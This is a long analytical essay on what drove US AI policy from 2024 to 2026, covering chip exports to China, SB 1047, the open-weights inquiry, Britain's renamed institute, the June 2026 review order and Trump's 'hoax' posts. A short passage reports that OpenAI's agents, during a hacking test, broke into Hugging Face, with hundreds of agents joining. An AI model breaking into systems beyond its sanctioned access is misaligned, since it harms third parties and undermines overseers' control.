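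Sacks did connect the sales to the race. He argued that if Chinese companies could buy American chips, they would buy fewer from Huawei, which would then have less reason to redouble its efforts to catch up, according to Michael West Media's *Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns*. Earlier in 2025, he had said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". In January 2026, when the bureau began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The new rule required independent testing of the chips and capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

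McGuire replied that the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the best American chip China could then buy, and better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years. A developer can also make up for older chips by using many of them. He calculated that three million H200s, which he thought Nvidia might sell in a year, would at least triple the computing power China could add in that time. Chinese companies might then catch up with American laboratories, or build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

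Other critics attacked the idea of keeping China dependent on American chips. Taiwan News reported that Stewart Baker, a former official at Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, called it "a delusion" because Beijing would push for its own chip industry no matter which chips it could buy. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, predicted that China would copy Nvidia's technology and try to put the company out of business, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

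Sacks and Baker disagree about whether Beijing's effort to make its own chips depends on what Chinese companies can buy from abroad. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks admitted that China was "rejecting our chips" and sounded unsure that his approach would work. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that American officials had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to let them in.

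These events support Baker's view more than Sacks's. China can turn chips away at the border, so it doesn't have to become dependent on them. But because Beijing turned them away, the three million chips McGuire worried about didn't reach China, and the sales probably did less damage than he feared.

The decision still reveals a good deal about American priorities. Officials said the race was too close for American laboratories to bear the burden of safety rules, then offered China the equipment it most lacked. Refusing to sell the H200 chip would have done far more to protect America's lead than exempting a few developers from reporting on their own tests. An official could believe in Sacks's theory of dependence, but under that theory winning means selling more American products, which is very close to what Nvidia wanted.

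Other motives may have mattered more than the race or Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) raised the question of how far Trump would go to steady relations with Xi. Trump approved the H200 more than ten months after he revoked Biden's AI order. In April 2025 he was still tightening controls, and Nvidia estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion. So the H200 decision is weaker evidence of what he wanted in January than of what he wanted by December.

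### A divided cabinet

The disagreement over chips became public in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and denies accusations that it passed them to China. He said that his own department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted the restrictions for months. According to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*, he added that Trump had "made it very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". However, Trump had announced eleven months earlier that China could buy the H200, which is above the H100.

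Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the H200 sales for months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Kessler resigned the day before Bessent spoke, amid reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Republican committee chairmen asked Huang and Kessler to appear before them, and the Republican senator John Kennedy wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify too, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

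Two days after Bessent's complaint, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the export controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of the split between departments.

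Some officials did put China first, but those who ran AI policy may not have. Lutnick, whom Bessent blamed for the delay, also renamed AISI. If his department was as relaxed about chips as his colleagues alleged, fear of China is a poor explanation for what it did to the institute. But the allegations come from rivals during a scandal, and Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that a person familiar with the department's investigation of Megaspeed denied that Nvidia had intervened.

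### How officials treated scientists

If the administration had changed its AI policy out of respect for LeCun and Ng, it would probably have respected scientists in other fields too. But in 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut more than half the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. The president's science council had no members all year.

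The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group, estimated that 95,000 employees left federal science agencies between September 2024 and December 2025, TribLive reported. This figure overstates Trump's effect because the count begins four months before he took office and some employees would have retired or changed jobs anyway. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-technology think tank, warned that the research cuts could shrink the economy by nearly $1 trillion over ten years. The cuts could also leave the United States behind China, which is investing heavily in research. They are therefore also hard to reconcile with the goal of winning the race with China.

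LeCun, one of the critics, complained in March 2025 about the threat to public research funding and said Europe might be able to attract some of the world's best scientists, according to The Next Web (2025). He had also criticized cuts at Harvard, Columbia and NASA. When President Emmanuel Macron promoted a scheme to bring foreign researchers to France, LeCun called it a "smart move". Few American scientists would have disagreed with him about funding, whereas his view of catastrophic risk was a minority opinion. If officials listened to him at all, they did so on catastrophic risk, where his colleagues were divided, and not on funding, where most of them agreed with him.

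Universities abroad tried to recruit American scientists. Aix-Marseille University in France offered places to about 15 and soon had more than 150 applications, according to Michigan Public (2025). The mathematician and Fields Medalist Terence Tao told PBS's *Top researchers consider leaving U.S. amid funding cuts* that departments in Europe, Australia and China had contacted him. He preferred to stay but feared losing the money for his students. Badaoui (2026), writing for a French research institute, says it is too early to speak of a large-scale brain drain, but she expects the pressure on universities and foreign students to harm the American technology sector, which depends on both.

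These policies are limited evidence about the administration's approach to AI. Its dispute with universities was largely about DEI and antisemitism, and its budget proposal tried to protect AI research while cutting much else. People often trust experts in one field but not in another, and LeCun worked for Meta, so an official who distrusted professors might still have trusted him.

Climate policy is a closer comparison. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five researchers known for disputing mainstream views on climate change. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited their work when it proposed to repeal the finding that underlies federal limits on greenhouse gases. So the administration was willing to recruit and cite dissenting scientists to justify a repeal. It had a legal reason to do so, because an agency must defend the reversal of a formal scientific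 finding in court, while a president can revoke an executive order without giving reasons. Officials could still have commissioned a similar report from LeCun and Ng to support their AI policy, but there is no sign that they tried. This counts against the idea that the skeptics supplied the official justification for revoking the AI order.

### Republicans against the White House

Republicans disagreed over the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Trump's allies in Congress wanted in his tax bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose state, Tennessee, had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and backed out of the deal. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

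The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. The newsletter writer thezvi, who hated the ban, wrote in *AI #123* that it had come "dangerously close to passing" before Blackburn retreated. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. But the ban could not have failed without Republicans, who held 53 of the 100 seats.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to work with Democrats to defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, campaigned against it on his podcast. Both men distrust large technology companies, and both supported restrictions on AI that went well beyond protecting state laws. In September Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing, a stricter rule than anything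 in Biden's order. In October Bannon, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted more limits on building data centres.

So contempt for AI safety was the position of one faction, whose best-known members came from the technology industry. This weakens the idea that Republicans were bound to reject AI safety because they were Republicans. The simpler partisan explanation, that Trump repealed the order because it was Biden's, is mostly unaffected. Hawley could dislike Biden's order and still want the federal government to test AI models, and the repeal provoked nothing like the revolt over state laws.

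Trump wanted to keep Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, a rare point of agreement according to Michigan Public's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025). John Villasenor of UCLA said in the same report that he expected Trump to depart from a "fear-based" narrative about AI. Siddiqui and colleagues, writing early in the term, saw continuity in chip controls, technical standards and limited talks with Beijing. They thought the most notable change was that officials avoided the word "safety".

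This fits a president who objected to how Biden talked about AI at least as much as to what he did. Another example is the chip rule of November 2026, which formally rescinded Biden's diffusion rule eighteen months after the Commerce Department had said it would, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same document set new licensing requirements for five countries and restricted what foreign data centres could do with American chips, which was part of the problem Biden's rule had addressed. Officials acting from partisan motives would be expected to do this, keeping a measure but issuing it under their own name. They may also have come to see why Biden's officials had wanted it.

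### Decisions that hurt leading firms

Companies disliked many of Trump's decisions. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. He took a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue in exchange for permission to sell there. Sacks attacked Anthropic, one of the most successful American AI companies, though Albergotti observed that the attack was convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors as well as for the White House.

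These decisions count against the idea that the industry as a whole dictated policy, but its companies seldom wanted the same thing. The H200 sales pleased Nvidia and alarmed Anthropic, which had pressed for tighter controls and would face stronger Chinese competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, described the permission as an attempt at a middle ground. Nvidia did not get everything it asked for. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that the administration refused to let it sell Blackwell chips to China. The newspaper attributed the H200 decision to the strong personal relationship Huang had built with Trump.

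Huang's access explains chip policy better than it explains the repeal of Biden's order. The order's reporting duty fell mainly on companies that buy Nvidia's chips, so the lobbying explanation for the repeal depends less on Nvidia than on investors such as Andreessen, who had complained about the order since 2023.

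## Comparison with California, Britain and the events of 2026

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models. The same day he asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to help the state work out better rules. No skeptical scientist played such a visible part in any federal decision in 2025.

California is a useful comparison because Republicans had no power over its decision. They also had none when Biden's Commerce Department studied open-weight models in 2024, or when Britain removed "safety" from its AI institute's name in 2025. In 2026 a different factor changed: the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slower pace and federal rules, and Trump refused.

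### The California bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut down any copy of the model they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. The bill asked for much more than Biden's order, which had only made developers report on their plans and tests.

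Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, and in August they and two other professors wrote that it was the bare minimum for effective regulation. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with frontier safety and that the bill would push engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic disliked the first version, obtained amendments, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but they disagreed about this bill.

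The skeptical scientists opposed the bill for different reasons. LeCun wrote that it rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few "delusional" think tanks. Ng objected that it regulated a technology instead of its uses. Li, writing in Fortune in August, argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, frighten open-source programmers with its shutdown rule, deprive academics of models to study, and do nothing about bias or deepfakes. She did not argue that catastrophe was impossible. By then Wiener had limited the shutdown rule to models that developers still controlled, which addressed part of her objection.

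Ten days after Li's article, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She cited Li, whom she described as California's top AI academic, and repeated Li's warning that the bill would harm American AI. The main federal documents of 2025 contain no citation of this kind. But Pelosi may have chosen Li to support an opinion she already held. She also mentioned several Democratic members of Congress who opposed the bill, and she represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

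Newsom was already warning against over-regulating AI in May, three months before Li's article. In mid-September he told a technology conference that he was trying to separate the "demonstrable" risks of AI from the "hypothetical" ones. Lutnick used the word "demonstrable" nine months later in his instructions to CAISI. By then it was common enough among politicians of both parties that he needn't have got it from a scientist or an investor.

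In his veto message, Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He criticized Wiener for singling out models by cost and size, even though a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. The second criticism resembles Ng's. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he did not accept LeCun's main claim. He named Li only in the accompanying announcement, as one of three academics who would advise him.

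Given this sequence, Li at most enabled the veto. She had more influence afterwards. A year to the day after the veto, and after the panel she co-led had reported, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He may have wanted Li mainly as cover for his veto, but he ended up signing a law on frontier models. Haas had this sort of outcome in mind when he wrote about experts brought in for political reasons.

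### The open-weights inquiry

Scientists' influence is easier to trace in the Commerce Department's 2024 inquiry into open-weight models. The department's telecommunications agency asked for comments in February, received more than 300, and reported in July. It based its analysis on "marginal risk", which is how much more a criminal could do with an open model than with a closed model, a search engine or a textbook. On this approach, officials shouldn't judge a model by whether a criminal could misuse it, because a criminal could misuse almost anything.

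Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford had made the same argument that February in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their 23 co-authors included Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Joelle Pineau of Meta, who had all signed the Mozilla statement. They wrote that a study of misuse should identify the threat, describe how serious that threat already is without open models, consider existing defences, and only then estimate what open models add. They found that most earlier studies of dangers such as biological weapons and phishing had skipped some of these steps, and concluded that nobody had enough evidence to say how much risk open models added.

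The agency cited the paper when it recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, though it found too little evidence to rule out restrictions permanently. The argument came before the decision, officials named its source, and their decision followed from it. None of the 2025 federal decisions has such a paper trail.

Other influences are still possible. Economists and safety regulators compared added risks long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and Meta pressed for the same outcome. Not everyone who wrote the paper was a skeptic. Someone who expects a catastrophe in ten years could accept that the open models of July 2024 added little risk, but would probably object to waiting for proof, since an open release is permanent.

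Trump's officials promoted open models more eagerly than Biden's had, but they inherited the policy of not restricting those models, and the scientists had helped shape that policy.

### Britain drops a word

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work would not change. Later that year the institute set up a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The government would have had little reason to pay for this research if it had shared LeCun's confidence.

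The institute did not shrink after its name changed. In May 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called it "the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world", according to The Week's *AI*.

Skeptical scientists had no obvious part in the renaming. Ministers dropped the word "safety" even though Bengio, one of the most worried scientists in the field, was advising them. He had chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain commissioned, which came out two weeks earlier. Ministers wanted American investment and good relations with Trump, and the Guardian reported later that month that they had delayed an AI bill to align with his administration. Kyle called the change a logical next step, and he may also have been sincere, because the institute had always tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking.

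A government could evidently drop the word "safety", as Britain did, without any scientist persuading it that the danger was remote. The renaming of the American institute four months later therefore doesn't need that explanation. But if British ministers were trying to please Washington, Britain isn't an independent test, because both renamings had the same cause, the Trump administration's dislike of the word.

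### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Until the spring of 2026, Trump's officials treated pre-release testing as voluntary. Then Anthropic gave about 50 companies early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies, partly for security reasons, and the National Security Agency used the model to search Microsoft's products for weaknesses.

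Early in May the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the administration was considering an executive order to create a working group on AI oversight, possibly with a formal government review of new models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their models, which CAISI would manage. Only a month before, officials had been pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency. Officials were also trying to classify Anthropic as a government supply-chain risk because it had refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models. At the same time, they were trying to get agencies access to Anthropic's Mythos model, so even people who had no wish to help the company evidently took the model's danger seriously.

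According to The Week's summary, The Verge gave three causes for the change. Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries were writing their own rules, and Sacks had lost his post. The second is the least convincing, since Vance had treated European rules as a warning. Sources disagree on when Sacks left. The Verge wrote that the White House pushed him out in March, whereas CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* says he stepped down in May. Platformer wrote in early May that he had "recently left". These accounts would be consistent if his departure was announced in March and took effect in May, but nobody has confirmed that. He was already gone when officials began discussing reviews if he left in March, but may still have been in office if he left in May.

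Sacks kept his influence after losing the post. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that the original plan was for a 90-day review. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long in frontier AI and could slow American laboratories while China raced ahead. Trump weakened the plan. The order he signed on 2 June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with their models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). National security agencies would get early access to the systems most capable of hacking, but could not approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed the order's other aims as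 better cybersecurity and more prosecution of cybercrime.

The blogger Mike Masnick called the plan more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's policy, but he was writing before Trump signed the order. Biden compelled developers to report their test results but did not require them to hand over a model. Trump asked for the model itself but let them refuse, so only companies that cooperate give up more than they would have under Biden.

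This is the clearest case of a demonstrated capability changing federal policy. Cybersecurity was the first "demonstrable risk" on the list that the Commerce Department gave CAISI in June 2025, and a year later officials reacted to a demonstration of that risk. This doesn't show that officials had begun to believe that people could lose control of AI, and it doesn't refute the skeptical scientists, who mostly accept that criminals will misuse AI. Company pressure just as clearly weakened the plan, and the people applying that pressure used the China argument.

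That May, Dean Ball, who had drafted Trump's Action Plan, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, proposed in the New York Times that Congress require audits of developers' safety claims by independent bodies under government supervision. Their proposed rule was stricter than any that Trump or Biden had imposed.

### The "hoax" posts of September

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei published an essay saying that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and that companies must improve their models more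 slowly. Musk replied "Dario is right". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Altman also agreed, but explained that he meant slower progress, not a stop.

Senator Bernie Sanders invited two scientists, Hinton and Max Tegmark, to brief senators of both parties in private on 16 September (Stan 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Tegmark is a physicist at MIT who has long campaigned on AI risk.

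Trump answered on 14 September in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (posts reproduced in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026)). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. The same day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference run by Sacks's podcast, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026)).

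Trump had now flatly denied catastrophic risk, which officials had not done in any of the main policy texts of 2025. Two years earlier he had told interviewers that AI frightened him. In the posts that outlets reprinted, he cited no scientist and no evidence about AI systems. He argued about motive instead, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

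Trump's argument that the rules would ruin the companies, and that their request was therefore suspicious, contradicts the charge of regulatory capture, which his officials had been making since Paris. If he is right, the rules wouldn't protect those companies from competitors, and the obvious explanation for the request is that the executives are really afraid. Sacks also opposed the regulation, but he kept to the older argument that week. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they wanted to, and said that if they didn't, their request was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

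Sacks and Vance were also more careful about the danger. Vance said that a company creating "Frankenstein" should stop, not come to the government for regulation. Sacks told CBS News, speaking of AI, that "if you can't control it, then don't do it". He thought the risks were manageable, blamed the panic on an election season, and warned that China would race ahead if American companies paused. Both men made the danger the companies' responsibility, so neither needed to think it was imaginary. They left out the possibility that drove Amodei's essay, that each company keeps going because it expects the others to.

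The posts were not very popular with voters. Polls collected by Hashim and colleagues found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Kamala Harris's thought it almost certain. Sixty percent wanted to slow AI down for safety even if China got ahead. Hashim is a critic of Trump's position, and some of the pollsters were arguing for a position of their own, but the Republican senator Susan Collins and the Senate candidate Mike Rogers also distanced themselves from Trump. AI was not a decisive issue for voters, who ranked it 22nd in importance. As in 2023 and 2024, there was little sign that Republican voters were pushing Trump towards his position.

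The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, a hostile account, suggested another motive, citing financial disclosures that showed Trump had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies. Basu offers a broader explanation, that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him credit for it.

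### Whether anyone cited the skeptics

If officials relied on skeptical scientists to protect them from Hinton's warnings, they would be expected to name those scientists in September 2026. Laboratory heads, departing employees and prominent academics were all telling the public that AI was dangerous, and the president was calling this a hoax. LeCun had not changed his mind. On 1 October, Fortune published an interview in which, according to its headline, he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

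No skeptical scientist is mentioned in the reports of Trump's posts and his call to the conference, or in Sacks's interview with CBS News. When Basu asked the White House about Silicon Valley's influence, the spokesperson Kush Desai replied that Trump listened to "a variety of subject matter experts", without naming any. Desai credited the president's "open line of communication with tech leaders" for widening America's lead. These few prominent statements are a small sample, but they come from the most heated two weeks of the debate, which makes them a better sample than a few speeches from a quiet year.

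One reason for the silence may be that few skeptics besides LeCun would have given the White House academic support for the "hoax" claim. In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he had watched clips of Altman, Huang and Sanders and found none of them credible. He distrusts Altman's promises, Huang's reassurance and Sanders's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

### The accord and what followed

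On 29 September, fifteen days after the posts, Trump signed an accord on frontier models with the leaders of six companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to independent audits and to protections against models gaining unintended access to systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

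The accord addresses unintended access, which is the kind of thing that happened at Hugging Face. Such access is a modest, practical version of what Hinton and Bengio fear, and it is close to the "evasion of human control" that Biden listed in 2023 and the Commerce Department left off CAISI's list in 2025. Trump called the fear a hoax but then accepted a promise to guard against part of it. He could do both without binding anyone because the accord is voluntary. The accord also let the laboratory heads show that they had done something, and it was compatible with Sacks's view that safety is the companies' job.

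The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing in law, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), but Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The order imposes nothing on private companies. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY". After the midterm elections in November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) described the rebranding as an attempt to repair the technology's poor reputation with voters.

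The change of name is odd evidence, but it suggests that the administration did not take its view of AI from LeCun. If it had, it probably would not have ordered its agencies to apply the word "superintelligent" to software as ordinary as a spam filter. Trump's officials seem to like the grandeur of the idea of superintelligence but not the fear that comes with it.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". He said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list doesn't include scientists, whether worried about AI risk or skeptical of it.

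Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by the end of the year each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also agreed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The White House added that recent discoveries by AI companies did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. On this narrow question, officials did argue that a risk was limited, citing the government's own assessment.

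### What moved policy in each case

The table gives the likeliest driver of each decision. Several of these are judgements that a new document could overturn.

| Decision | Part played by scientists | Companies and investors | Party in power | Likeliest driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on open-weight models, July 2024 | Officials cited academics who opposed restrictions | Meta opposed restrictions | Democrats | Expert analysis, which Meta also liked |
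| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Split; Pelosi cited Li, and Newsom appointed her | Most opposed the bill | Democrats | Worry about driving companies away |
| British renaming, February 2025 | Bengio still advised the government | No clear role | Labour | Relations with Washington, probably |
| Plan to review models, May 2026 | No visible role | Anthropic showed officials what Mythos could do | Republicans | A demonstrated capability |
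| Weaker order, June 2026 | No visible role | Sacks and industry leaders wanted a shorter review | Republicans | Company pressure, with China as the argument |
| Refusal to regulate, September 2026 | Hinton and others urged restraint; officials named no skeptic | Laboratory heads wanted rules; Sacks and his podcast allies did not | Republicans | Trump's own politics |
| Accord, September 2026 | No visible role | Six companies signed | Republicans | Public alarm, and companies willing to volunteer |

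The split among companies in September is the best test of the lobbying explanation. If the laboratories had dictated policy, Trump would have changed position when they did. Instead he stayed with the investors and Huang, whose company sells chips and gains from a fast race. The explanation therefore fits those investors and chip sellers better than industry as a whole.

Party affiliation explains less of the turn away from AI safety than it seemed to in 2025. Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill and Britain's Labour ministers held back an AI bill, though neither was at odds with Biden. Party better explains the difference in tone. No Democrat in these cases called the danger a hoax, and Newsom conceded that a catastrophe was possible even as he vetoed the bill.

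Both clear citations of skeptical scientists or their allies come from Democrats. This could mean that the scientists influenced Democrats and not Republicans, but Democratic politicians also gained more from quoting a Stanford professor than a president who was cutting university research did. The lack of citations from the administration is still evidence against the scientists' influence, but it would be stronger evidence if the administration had liked to quote professors.

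Seven decisions are too few to separate four explanations with any confidence, particularly when so much else differs between them. A governor answers to different voters than a president does, and a British minister has to think about Washington. AI systems in September 2026 could do things that nobody had to consider in July 2024, so the same scientific argument was easier to accept in one year than in the other. The decisions also aren't independent. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 and then advised the White House, and Sacks appears in every federal decision from June to September 2026.
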